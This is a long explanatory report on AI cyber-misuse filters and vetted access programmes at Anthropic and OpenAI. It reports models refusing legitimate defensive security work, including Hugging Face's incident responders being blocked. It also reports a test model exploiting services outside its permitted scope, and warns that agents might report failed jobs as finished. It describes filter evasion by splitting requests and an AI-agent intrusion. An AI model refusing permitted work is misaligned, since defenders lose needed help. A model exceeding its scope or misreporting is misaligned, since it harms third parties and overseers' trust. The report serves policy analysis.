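The filter blocks 50,940 requests, and about 98% of them are harmless. If 1% of requests were malicious instead, about 83% of the blocked requests would still be harmless. Nobody knows the true share of malicious requests. Even the companies can only estimate it, because they can't see users' intentions.

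A filter can be worthwhile even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless. In the example, the filter interrupts about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one it stops. That would be worthwhile if most of the 50 users lost a minute and the malicious request would have led to an attacker encrypting a hospital's network, but not if the attacker then sent the same request to an open-weight model.

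The interruptions also affect frequent users most. Someone who asks one security question a month would rarely notice a 5% error rate, but an analyst who sends 200 requests a day would be blocked about ten times a day. If the errors were independent, an automated process that needs 50 requests in a row to go through would finish less than 8% of the time.

### How often do models refuse defensive work?

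Tech Jacks Solutions reported that, according to Anthropic at launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* adds the company's concession that the guardrails "sometimes catch harmless requests". Its headline is misleading because the 5% includes justified triggers. The average also covers all users, most of whom presumably weren't doing security work, so it could be accurate even if the filter stopped every penetration tester every day.

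Independent tests in the same period gave very different figures, depending on the questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects three of them:

- Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions.
- The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long practical tasks, recorded refusals on about 35%.
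- Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its cybersecurity and biology questions.

In a smaller test by seconds0, the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. None of these tests measured defensive security work specifically, but the Vals AI result suggests that at launch the subject alone was often enough to trigger a block.

In July, after Anthropic had changed the classifier, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested attack and defence separately. The offensive test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden code. In the defensive test, the model had to search logs from a staged website defacement and ransomware attack and answer 31 questions about what the intruders had done. Each model took both tests three times.

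| Model | Offensive runs refused (of 117) | Puzzles solved | Defensive runs with a refusal (of 93) | Defensive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | 5 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unverified account | 106 | 9.4% | 0 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 2 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 0 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 0 | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |

For this kind of log investigation, the filter did roughly what Anthropic intends. Refusals affected about 5% of Fable 5's runs but didn't reduce its score, because the scoring gave credit if a later attempt succeeded. The older Opus 4.8 scored higher, but its lead may come from memory, since the questions are public and old. Without access to the logs, Opus 4.8 still earned half the points, while Fable 5 earned about 15%.

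An unvetted penetration tester faces a much worse choice. Fable 5 refused every puzzle before taking a single step, while a free Chinese model solved 86% of them for about $1.45 each. Sol improved from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, but its defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. A looser filter wouldn't explain that drop, so something else probably changed between the runs. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the differences to verification alone. The puzzles are also practice exercises, which are much easier than breaking into a well-protected company.

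Older models refused some defensive work too. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 conversations from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were therefore legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, but the rate varied a lot by task:

- system hardening, which means closing off ways into a computer: 43.8%
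- malware analysis: 34.3%
- vulnerability assessment: 22.7%
- incident response: 18.9%
- log analysis: none

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, so these rates don't describe Fable 5. Campbell and colleagues also counted vague advice as a refusal, which raises the rates. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them, and this pattern is more useful than the rates themselves. The researchers call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but requests about exploits may ask for riskier things on average.

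The models refused students more often when the students said they were authorised. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% for requests without one. When the researchers removed these statements from the requests that had them, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to treat such claims as deceptive. That would have some basis, since the state-linked group that misused Claude in 2025 also claimed to be doing defensive testing.

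A person can rephrase a refused question, but an automated defender may not be able to. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to an intrusion might fail at one step and still report the job as finished, though they didn't test such an agent.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop relying on broad topic bans, which produce inconsistent decisions and are easy to get around by splitting a request into pieces. It proposes ignoring what users say about their intentions and scoring the technical content of each request. Three of the five scores measure how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do and how technically complex the work is. The other two measure how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users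 need it. The usefulness and frequency of a defensive request would therefore count in favor of answering it, even if it contained alarming words. Several of the researchers work for the testing company Irregular.

### The Hugging Face responders

The clearest case of a filter hindering defenders during a real attack comes from Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The company had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack, identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code.

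Hugging Face didn't initially name the models that refused its requests. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) used Hugging Face's later technical report to identify them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the blocked tasks were malware analysis and incident response. Anthropic lists both as benign uses, so the blocks were failures by its own standard. Switching to an older model was no solution, since Opus also refused.

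This seems to conflict with the test in which Fable 5 refused in only 5 of 93 defensive runs. Different inputs may explain the different results. In the test, an agent searched the logs for answers to specific questions. Hugging Face submitted large volumes of raw attack commands, which look much more like an attacker's work. Hugging Face hasn't published the refused requests, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

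The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company. Hugging Face says that with AI it did in hours what would usually take days, so the blocks don't seem to have done much lasting damage. But Hugging Face has AI engineers and powerful computers, which a hospital or a small business usually lacks. In the comments under its disclosure, readers argued about what hardware a smaller victim would need.

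Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing a capable model they can run themselves. The advice is sensible, though it also suits the company's interests, since hosting open-weight models is a large part of its business. The company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Other practitioners drew similar conclusions. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, pointed out that the attacking agent had no usage restrictions while the victim's own investigators did. The attackers were OpenAI's models in a test, however, so the case doesn't show that criminals had the same freedom. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said that no frontier developer offered incident responders a verified way around the guardrails. But OpenAI had been running an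 access scheme for vetted security users since February, though a company that first applies while an intruder is in its network may still get access too late.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* looks at the day-to-day work of security operations teams, which watch a company's systems for attacks. Talos is the threat research group of Cisco, which sells security products. Talos argues that most teams can't afford to run frontier-class models themselves, so they depend on a few providers whose filters protect the general public but get in the way of security work. For example, a model may refuse to deobfuscate code, or make sense of code that someone has deliberately scrambled. Talos recommends that companies record how often their models refuse and plan around the results. Few companies have published such records, so most of the evidence from practitioners is still anecdotal.

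### Did Anthropic tighten the filter too much in July?

Anthropic reports that the classifier it added after the June order blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover modified versions of the technique. The company also says that when the original technique gets through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic accepted more false alarms in everyday coding, without saying how many more, to block a technique that it said had exposed only routine defensive work. The export controls were still in force, so Anthropic had a strong reason to satisfy the government even if it thought the danger was slight.

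Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's report, had predicted that "fixing" the bypass would slow defenders down. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this had happened. Routine coding and debugging are, in her words, "the daily work of defense", and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they will get the weaker model whenever the filter makes a mistake.

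She compared the filters to the American export controls of the 1990s, which treated strong encryption as a weapon. Because of those controls, browsers and web services shipped with weak encryption, and attackers took advantage. The comparison is imperfect, since weak encryption left everyone who used those products exposed, while a blocked Fable 5 user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a good model by recent standards. But in both cases a control on a dual-use technology can leave software less secure, because stopping a model from finding flaws doesn't remove them from the code.

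Moussouris wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to stop defenders or drive up computing costs. Anthropic had already argued, in the post announcing Fable 5's return, that the margin makes jailbreaks harder and more expensive to find, and that most of the ones people do find will reach nothing dangerous. The company also promised to reduce the false alarms. Both sides agree that the filter blocks harmless work, but they disagree about whether the protection is worth it. Neither published figures on how much time defenders had lost or how many attacks the wider margin had prevented.

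She also warned that other American developers would adopt oversensitive filters to avoid export controls of their own. In the July tests, OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 106 of 117 offensive runs without verification, while GPT-5.5 refused 7. But Sol was also more capable, and OpenAI had first released it under an agreement with the government, so the June order may not explain the increase in refusals.

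Anthropic seems to have loosened the filter since then, as it reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2. It also loosened its biology filter in August, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a classifier that triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch. The cyber figure doesn't show how many of the avoided blocks would have been on harmless requests, and nobody outside the company has measured the change. In the invented example above, if blocks fell by 60% with no loss in detection, the filter would block 30,564 fewer harmless requests, but about 95% of the remaining blocks would still be mistakes.

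### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Every jailbreak leaves a developer with a choice between tightening the filter, and so blocking more harmless work, and leaving the gap open. The draft severity scale that Anthropic has published is meant to inform that choice. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score is for results that match an expert's work or greatly speed it up. The score is lower if most of the results are wrong and an expert has to sort them.
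- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published technique gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to develop and that they kept confidential gets zero.

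The scores add up to one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Developers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if they had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

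Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j was a free component that a huge number of Java programs used to record events. If an attacker got a program to record a specially written line of text, the program would fetch and run the attacker's code. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that leads a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. That jailbreak would be severe because it would give an attacker a way into systems around the world. The same jailbreak today would be a CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

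By that logic, Amazon's technique would also be a CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models holds. But the scale has no rule for who should make such comparisons or which models to include. It also has no score for the harmless requests that a fix would block, so a developer could use it to rate the danger of a jailbreak and still not know whether the fix was worth the disruption to defenders.

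## How do access programmes for vetted defenders work?

A developer can spare defenders some of these blocks by checking who they are and loosening the filter only for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and both rewrote their rules several times in 2026. Anthropic's programme now gives every member the same models but varies the safeguards. At OpenAI, a member's tier affects both the safeguards and which models they can use.

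### Anthropic: from chosen partners to applications

In April, Anthropic picked about 50 organisations as the first members of Project Glasswing. When it added about 150 more on 2 June, it looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

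A company that makes software for power stations could pass that test, but a bug hunter working alone could not. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. That is at least a thousand times the number it had given access to.

The Cyber Verification Program began separately, to loosen the filter on public models. According to Anthropic, it covered only Opus and Sonnet in July, so joining did not give defenders access to Mythos. On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and included Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, in all of them. An independent researcher on a paid plan can now apply for a model that was open only to large institutions in the spring, though with more safeguards than a professional red team would get.

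The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Anthropic had listed the first two as benign in July, so vetting for that work mainly protects defenders from being blocked by the filter by mistake. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight controls and interbank transfer systems. Anthropic explained in October that Glasswing members move into this top tier and don't need new approval for current models.

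An individual applicant shows a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. In-house red teams must also name their leader, show that the organisation has an established security programme, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for reporting a flaw.

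Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. Well-known applicants may wait less. A researcher writing for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning and approved three hours later. The researcher guessed that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or conference talks. This was one person's experience under the earlier rules, but the current evidence requirements also favour people with a public record.

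Anthropic may turn down even a genuine security organisation if the applicant's government could force it to hand over access, or if someone could divert the capability elsewhere. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### OpenAI: two layers of refusal

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February with a fairly light check. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

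In April OpenAI introduced such a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, an OpenAI cyber researcher, telling reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But OpenAI limited the first release to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and expected reviews to take time. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined Trusted Access, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also gave the model to the American and British government testing institutes, CAISI and AISI.

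Two requests in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) show how the levels of access differed in May. The first was for a proof-of-concept exploit for a known, serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second was to run the exploit against a live website and make the server report its operating system. GPT-5.5 refused this even with Trusted Access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber did it.

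OpenAI said that training had mainly made GPT-5.5-Cyber more willing to carry out requests than GPT-5.5, and that it was not meant to be much more skilled. A request to attack a live site included no proof of permission, so at this level of access the developer relies on what it already knows about the user.

On 10 August OpenAI sorted its offers into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A request can fail because a classifier blocks it or because the model has been trained to refuse it. Blue removed the classifier-based blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's own refusals. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

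The gap between them was very large on the hardest work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as bypassing logins or chaining exploits, that each model completed:

- GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0%

OpenAI wrote this test to show what Red unlocks, so the results are weak evidence about everyday defence. In the July test by Kassianik and colleagues, Sol solved far more hacking puzzles once the testers' account was verified. Verification can therefore make a big difference to practice exercises but almost none to the most dangerous requests. Models that refuse fewer requests also don't always perform better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI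 attributed to its shorter reports.

### The rules side by side

By the end of November, the main tiers compared as follows. OpenAI's general models are those not specially trained for security.

| | Anthropic Defense Access | Anthropic Red Team Access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Adults, companies and governments | Companies |
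| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Incident response, malware analysis, testing patches | Advanced testing and vulnerability research |
| Models with looser safeguards | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | The same models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Those models plus Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models and GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
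| Account security | Two-step login, with stricter rules from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login, controlled devices, background checks | Individuals need a physical security key | Set during the company's onboarding |
| Storage of requests | Required, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions | Depends on the customer's separate data settings | Depends on the customer's separate data settings |

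Anthropic's Red Team Access tier allows up to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access up to 25, while Defense Access has no default limit. In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

OpenAI bans unauthorised and malicious use, but the list of techniques it blocks has changed. In May it said that Trusted Access would continue to block credential theft. In August it gave examples of what Red unlocks, including a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so someone who steals them may be able to take over the accounts. A red team may have a good reason to show a client that this is possible. But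 at this level, OpenAI can distinguish a red team from a thief only by whether they have permission, and the code doesn't show that.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level and said on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the model's strongest cyber functions. OpenAI could still sell Astra to the public because different customers get different safeguards.

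By 30 November, looser access to Astra had expanded beyond the original testers. Organisations approved for Daybreak Red could use the model with reduced refusals. Everyone else whose account included Astra got the standard safeguards, and approval for Daybreak Blue usually didn't change that. OpenAI says it is working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until then, an independent researcher can use Astra with the standard safeguards or the less capable GPT-6 Sol with looser ones.

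The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is stricter and requires Red approval for the request itself. A Blue user whose employer has Red approval can still get reduced refusals on Astra, according to OpenAI, but would lose them by leaving to work alone, even with the same skills and identity documents. In August OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations. Individuals can no longer apply, though OpenAI says some may have access as an exception.

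The top level of access is to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and also rates Critical. OpenAI announced the model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. It went first to selected Red customers, who need separate approval. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to extend it to everyone in Red. Requests through OpenAI's API must come from network addresses the customer has registered.

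On RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably had about 20. OpenAI ran this small test itself, but the 100% refusal rate leaves little doubt that Blue users are restricted.

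### What access costs

The main expense for defenders is using the models rather than getting approved. In July, Anthropic described its verification programme as free, though members need a paid plan. Members on Pro, the basic plan for individuals, can use Mythos only by paying for extra usage. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined.

For larger jobs, companies charge by the token. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. That is a fifth less than Glasswing participants paid for Mythos Preview after using up their credits. An audit that read 10 million tokens and wrote 1 million would cost $375 with Mythos Preview and $300 with GPT-6 Cyber. Real bills could differ by much more, because one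 model may write several times as many tokens as another on the same job.

Large searches quickly become too expensive for volunteers. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential issues, or roughly $1,270 each. OpenAI ran that search itself and did not charge the maintainers.

Approval is of limited use to a project with no budget unless it comes with credits. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits in February, and the first recipients it named, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, were specialists. Its *Daybreak* page now offers $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits are also a way to win customers. OpenAI presumably counts them at its selling price, so the programme would cost it less than $1 billion.

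### Clients' code and the developer's records

Most penetration testers work on other people's systems, which complicates both companies' rules. Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent bug bounty work. Even a firm with Red Team Access needs a second approval for each service it sells before using Claude for clients. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and the client may see only finished work that those staff have reviewed.

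OpenAI lets approved users test someone else's system if the owner has explicitly authorised it. It doesn't let them build Daybreak into a product or pass access on to customers. Security vendors can do so through the separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI launched in June. Vendors in the programme could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. Anthropic has moved more slowly. In October it wasn't accepting applications for customer products, and by December it was accepting them only for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers.

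Monitoring creates a harder problem because it can expose clients' confidential information. Anthropic requires most members to let it store their requests and the model's answers, and its staff review cases that automated systems flag. If a tester were working on the photo viewer with the missing caption check, those records could include the client's source code, a description of the unrepaired flaw and the image that triggers it. The tester's contract may forbid sharing any of that. Stored records from many clients would also be a valuable target for thieves.

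Anthropic has gradually made room for organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't keep requests and answers. An early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded them. By July they could join by setting up a separate workspace with storage turned on. Now, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for their internal work in the programme. Anthropic also plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control, but it wasn't generally available at the start of December. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support Anthropic's human reviews, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there.

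OpenAI treats data storage separately from Daybreak approval, which neither grants nor cancels zero data retention. Customers must set up a safeguard called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that customers can also continue to opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their Daybreak use.

Neither company can keep customers' data completely confidential and still monitor well. An attacker can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces, and a developer that keeps no records is less likely to connect them. Keeping the data in the customer's own cloud is a sensible compromise for a large bank, but a two-person testing firm may not have the staff to manage that setup.

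### How defenders lose access

Members can lose access without doing anything malicious. If an organisation in Anthropic's console exceeds its seat limit for Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it is back under the limit. Individual Daybreak users lose approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. After fixing the problem, they have to verify their identity again and wait for a review, which they may not pass.

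OpenAI says it removed access from individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected by a technical issue in its verification process, which it has corrected. It apologised, writing "This was our error," and invited those users to reapply under the current requirements, but didn't promise to restore their access. The researcher on OpenAI's forum who failed a new identity check after losing access had gone through this procedure.

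OpenAI hasn't explained the fault. Fixing it meant removing people, so the most likely explanation is that the old process had approved some accounts without a proper check. If so, some unverified people had looser safeguards for a time, and OpenAI was right to recheck them. But it could have given established users a grace period, or at least a person to appeal to. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

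OpenAI asks users who contact support about a blocked request to describe their work in a brief, redacted form, without secrets or exploit targets. This helps protect clients, but the redacted description may omit the details that would show the work was legitimate.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, and it can withdraw access at its own discretion. Defenders also lose access when companies retire models on their ordinary commercial schedules. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, so teams that have built testing systems around it must switch to another model by then.

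### What vetting can establish

Identity checks can show that an applicant is a real person or a registered company. References and past reports can show that the applicant has done security work. These checks keep out casual criminals, who don't want to give their names, and make it easier to find a member who later misuses the model.

Access programmes can't show that a particular test has the owner's permission. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is a promise about future tests. OpenAI relies on similar legal declarations. An honest tester with full access to the programme could still attack a stranger's system by mistyping a network address or by testing a server that the client doesn't own.

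A patient state agency could probably get through some of the checks too. The group that misused Claude for espionage in 2025 claimed to be doing defensive testing for a security firm. Under Anthropic's current rules, a small testing firm without accreditation needs a year-old registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client document. An intelligence service with a year to prepare could set up a company that meets all four requirements. But it would risk losing that year of preparation, because Anthropic could close the account after one suspicious job.

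Vetting is also weak on ownership. Checking a passport or a company number wouldn't have settled the disagreement over SK Telecom, which concerned its parent group's interests in China. Anthropic now says it weighs an applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could compel access. This requires political judgement as well as paperwork, and honest firms may fail because of the country they are in, whatever they do.

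Vetting also covers the organisation more closely than its staff. An administrator can add people to Red Team Access without a new application, up to the limit of 75, as long as they belong to the named team and meet the security rules. Background checks reduce the risk of a dishonest employee, but the organisation does them, and Anthropic asks it to attest to this. An insider attacking an unauthorised target would send requests much like those of a colleague doing authorised work.

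Both companies therefore need to monitor members after admitting them. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation. This should help when an honest user has set out which systems are in scope and the model goes beyond them, but it helps less with a dishonest user, who can describe the victim's network as his own.

### Stolen accounts and agents that leave the agreed scope

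A thief who takes over a vetted account skips the review. The companies' main protection is a login that a fake website can't capture. If a tester types a password and a six-digit code into a fake login page, the thief can use both on the real page within seconds. A hardware security key instead signs a one-time challenge with a secret that never leaves the key. It ties the signature to the address of the site requesting it, so the real site will reject a signature made for the fake one.

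Software often logs in with an API key, a long string that works for anyone who copies it. Until 15 December, Anthropic allows such keys for Defense Access in its console only if they expire within seven days, and after that date it won't allow them at all. Organisations in the higher tiers must already turn them off there. Malicious software on a tester's computer could still send requests after the tester has logged in, so Anthropic requires organisations in the higher tiers to control the devices testers use and limit which outside systems those devices can connect to.

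Strict access rules can burden small users. OpenAI requires a physical security key for individual Daybreak access, even if the user works inside a business workspace, and doesn't accept the TrustKey T110 or T120. A user who loses every login method and all recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Account recovery through a support chat would be worse for a tool that can attack live systems, because a thief could get in the same way.

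Even an authorised user can cause harm if the model attacks the wrong system. OpenAI tested this by giving models an opportunity to exploit a service outside the permitted scope. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber did so in about 5.5% of tests and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did. This suggests a large improvement, but GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, so it may do better on tests that resemble that incident than in an unfamiliar network. OpenAI still recommends isolating the model, limiting its permissions and having a person oversee high-risk work.

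The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai* reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Claude Mythos within just over a month of Anthropic announcing it for selected partners. Neither this report nor the White House's later suspicion about a China-linked group establishes that anyone used the model in an attack. But the leak suggests that a programme with only about 50 partners was already too large to keep the model entirely among them.

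## What does restriction do to the security market and to national leadership in AI?

Suppose a bank asks two security firms to bid for an audit of its payment software. One firm has approval to use Mythos on clients' systems, and the other has to use an older public model. The approved firm may win the contract even if its testers are less skilled. Axios observed in June that a cybersecurity advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models.

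Approval also gives a vendor more time to build tools around the model before its rivals can start. The advantage should be greatest in exploit work and in audits of old, heavily tested software, where models differ most, but small in everyday code review. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether approved vendors have won more business. AISLE has used ordinary models to find some of the same flaws that Mythos found, so a specialist firm can compete without approval on at least some jobs.

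### Who gets left out?

The rules bar independent researchers from applying to Anthropic for exploit development or to OpenAI for Daybreak Red, however good their record, so a bug bounty hunter competes with company teams that can apply. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some researchers who do have access don't understand what kind it is or how much freedom it gives them.

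Small firms face eligibility rules that have little to do with skill. Two excellent testers who started a company in the spring would fail Anthropic's one-year rule for firms without accreditation. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, criticised the June open letter partly because most defenders couldn't get Mythos anyway. Neither developer appears to publish how many small firms it turns away.

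Volunteer maintainers receive findings from Anthropic without paying for the search, and many already have more reports than they can handle. But they can't use the model themselves, for example to attack a proposed patch before they release it. Daniel Stenberg got a Mythos scan of curl only because someone else ran it for him.

The evidence is thinnest for hospitals and local governments. Anthropic's June expansion included healthcare organisations, but it favoured those whose failure could affect more than 100 million people, a threshold that a county hospital or town council would not meet. These smaller organisations can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, but few employ anyone who could run an audit with it, so access may not be their main problem.

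Defenders outside the United States have the best-documented complaint. In April, POLITICO asked eight European national cyber agencies about Mythos Preview. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it couldn't test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AISI had already tested the model. Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reports that the first group of users included no EU-based organisation.

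Diplomacy seems to have decided who got access in some later cases. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI* named the banks as MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, and quoted Spain's economy minister saying Europe's talks had made limited progress. By July, Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, described Washington as deciding which NATO allies could use the most capable cyber models.

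ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The June order probably caused part of that delay. On 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron had said he expected progress on wider access in the coming weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

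The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that safety may justify limits on access, but objects that developers often don't explain their criteria or how they reach decisions. It warns that this may stop European authorities and infrastructure operators from using the models in time. The delays are well established, but the plan doesn't identify a breach that earlier access would have prevented, and nobody has shown what harm the delays did.

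### Developers that sell what they ration

Anthropic decides which security companies may use Mythos, and it also sells Claude Security, a scanning product that competes with some of theirs. OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest with Daybreak. A developer could favour its own product by refusing a rival access, approving it late or allowing it only a narrow use. It could also learn how a rival's tool works from the rival's stored requests.

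Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own scanner, which is the clearest sign of a problem. Semgrep's tests showed that the harness mattered more than the model, but it couldn't try Mythos in its own harness. There may have been a good security reason for the restriction, but it prevented a competitor from building on the model or comparing it fairly with others.

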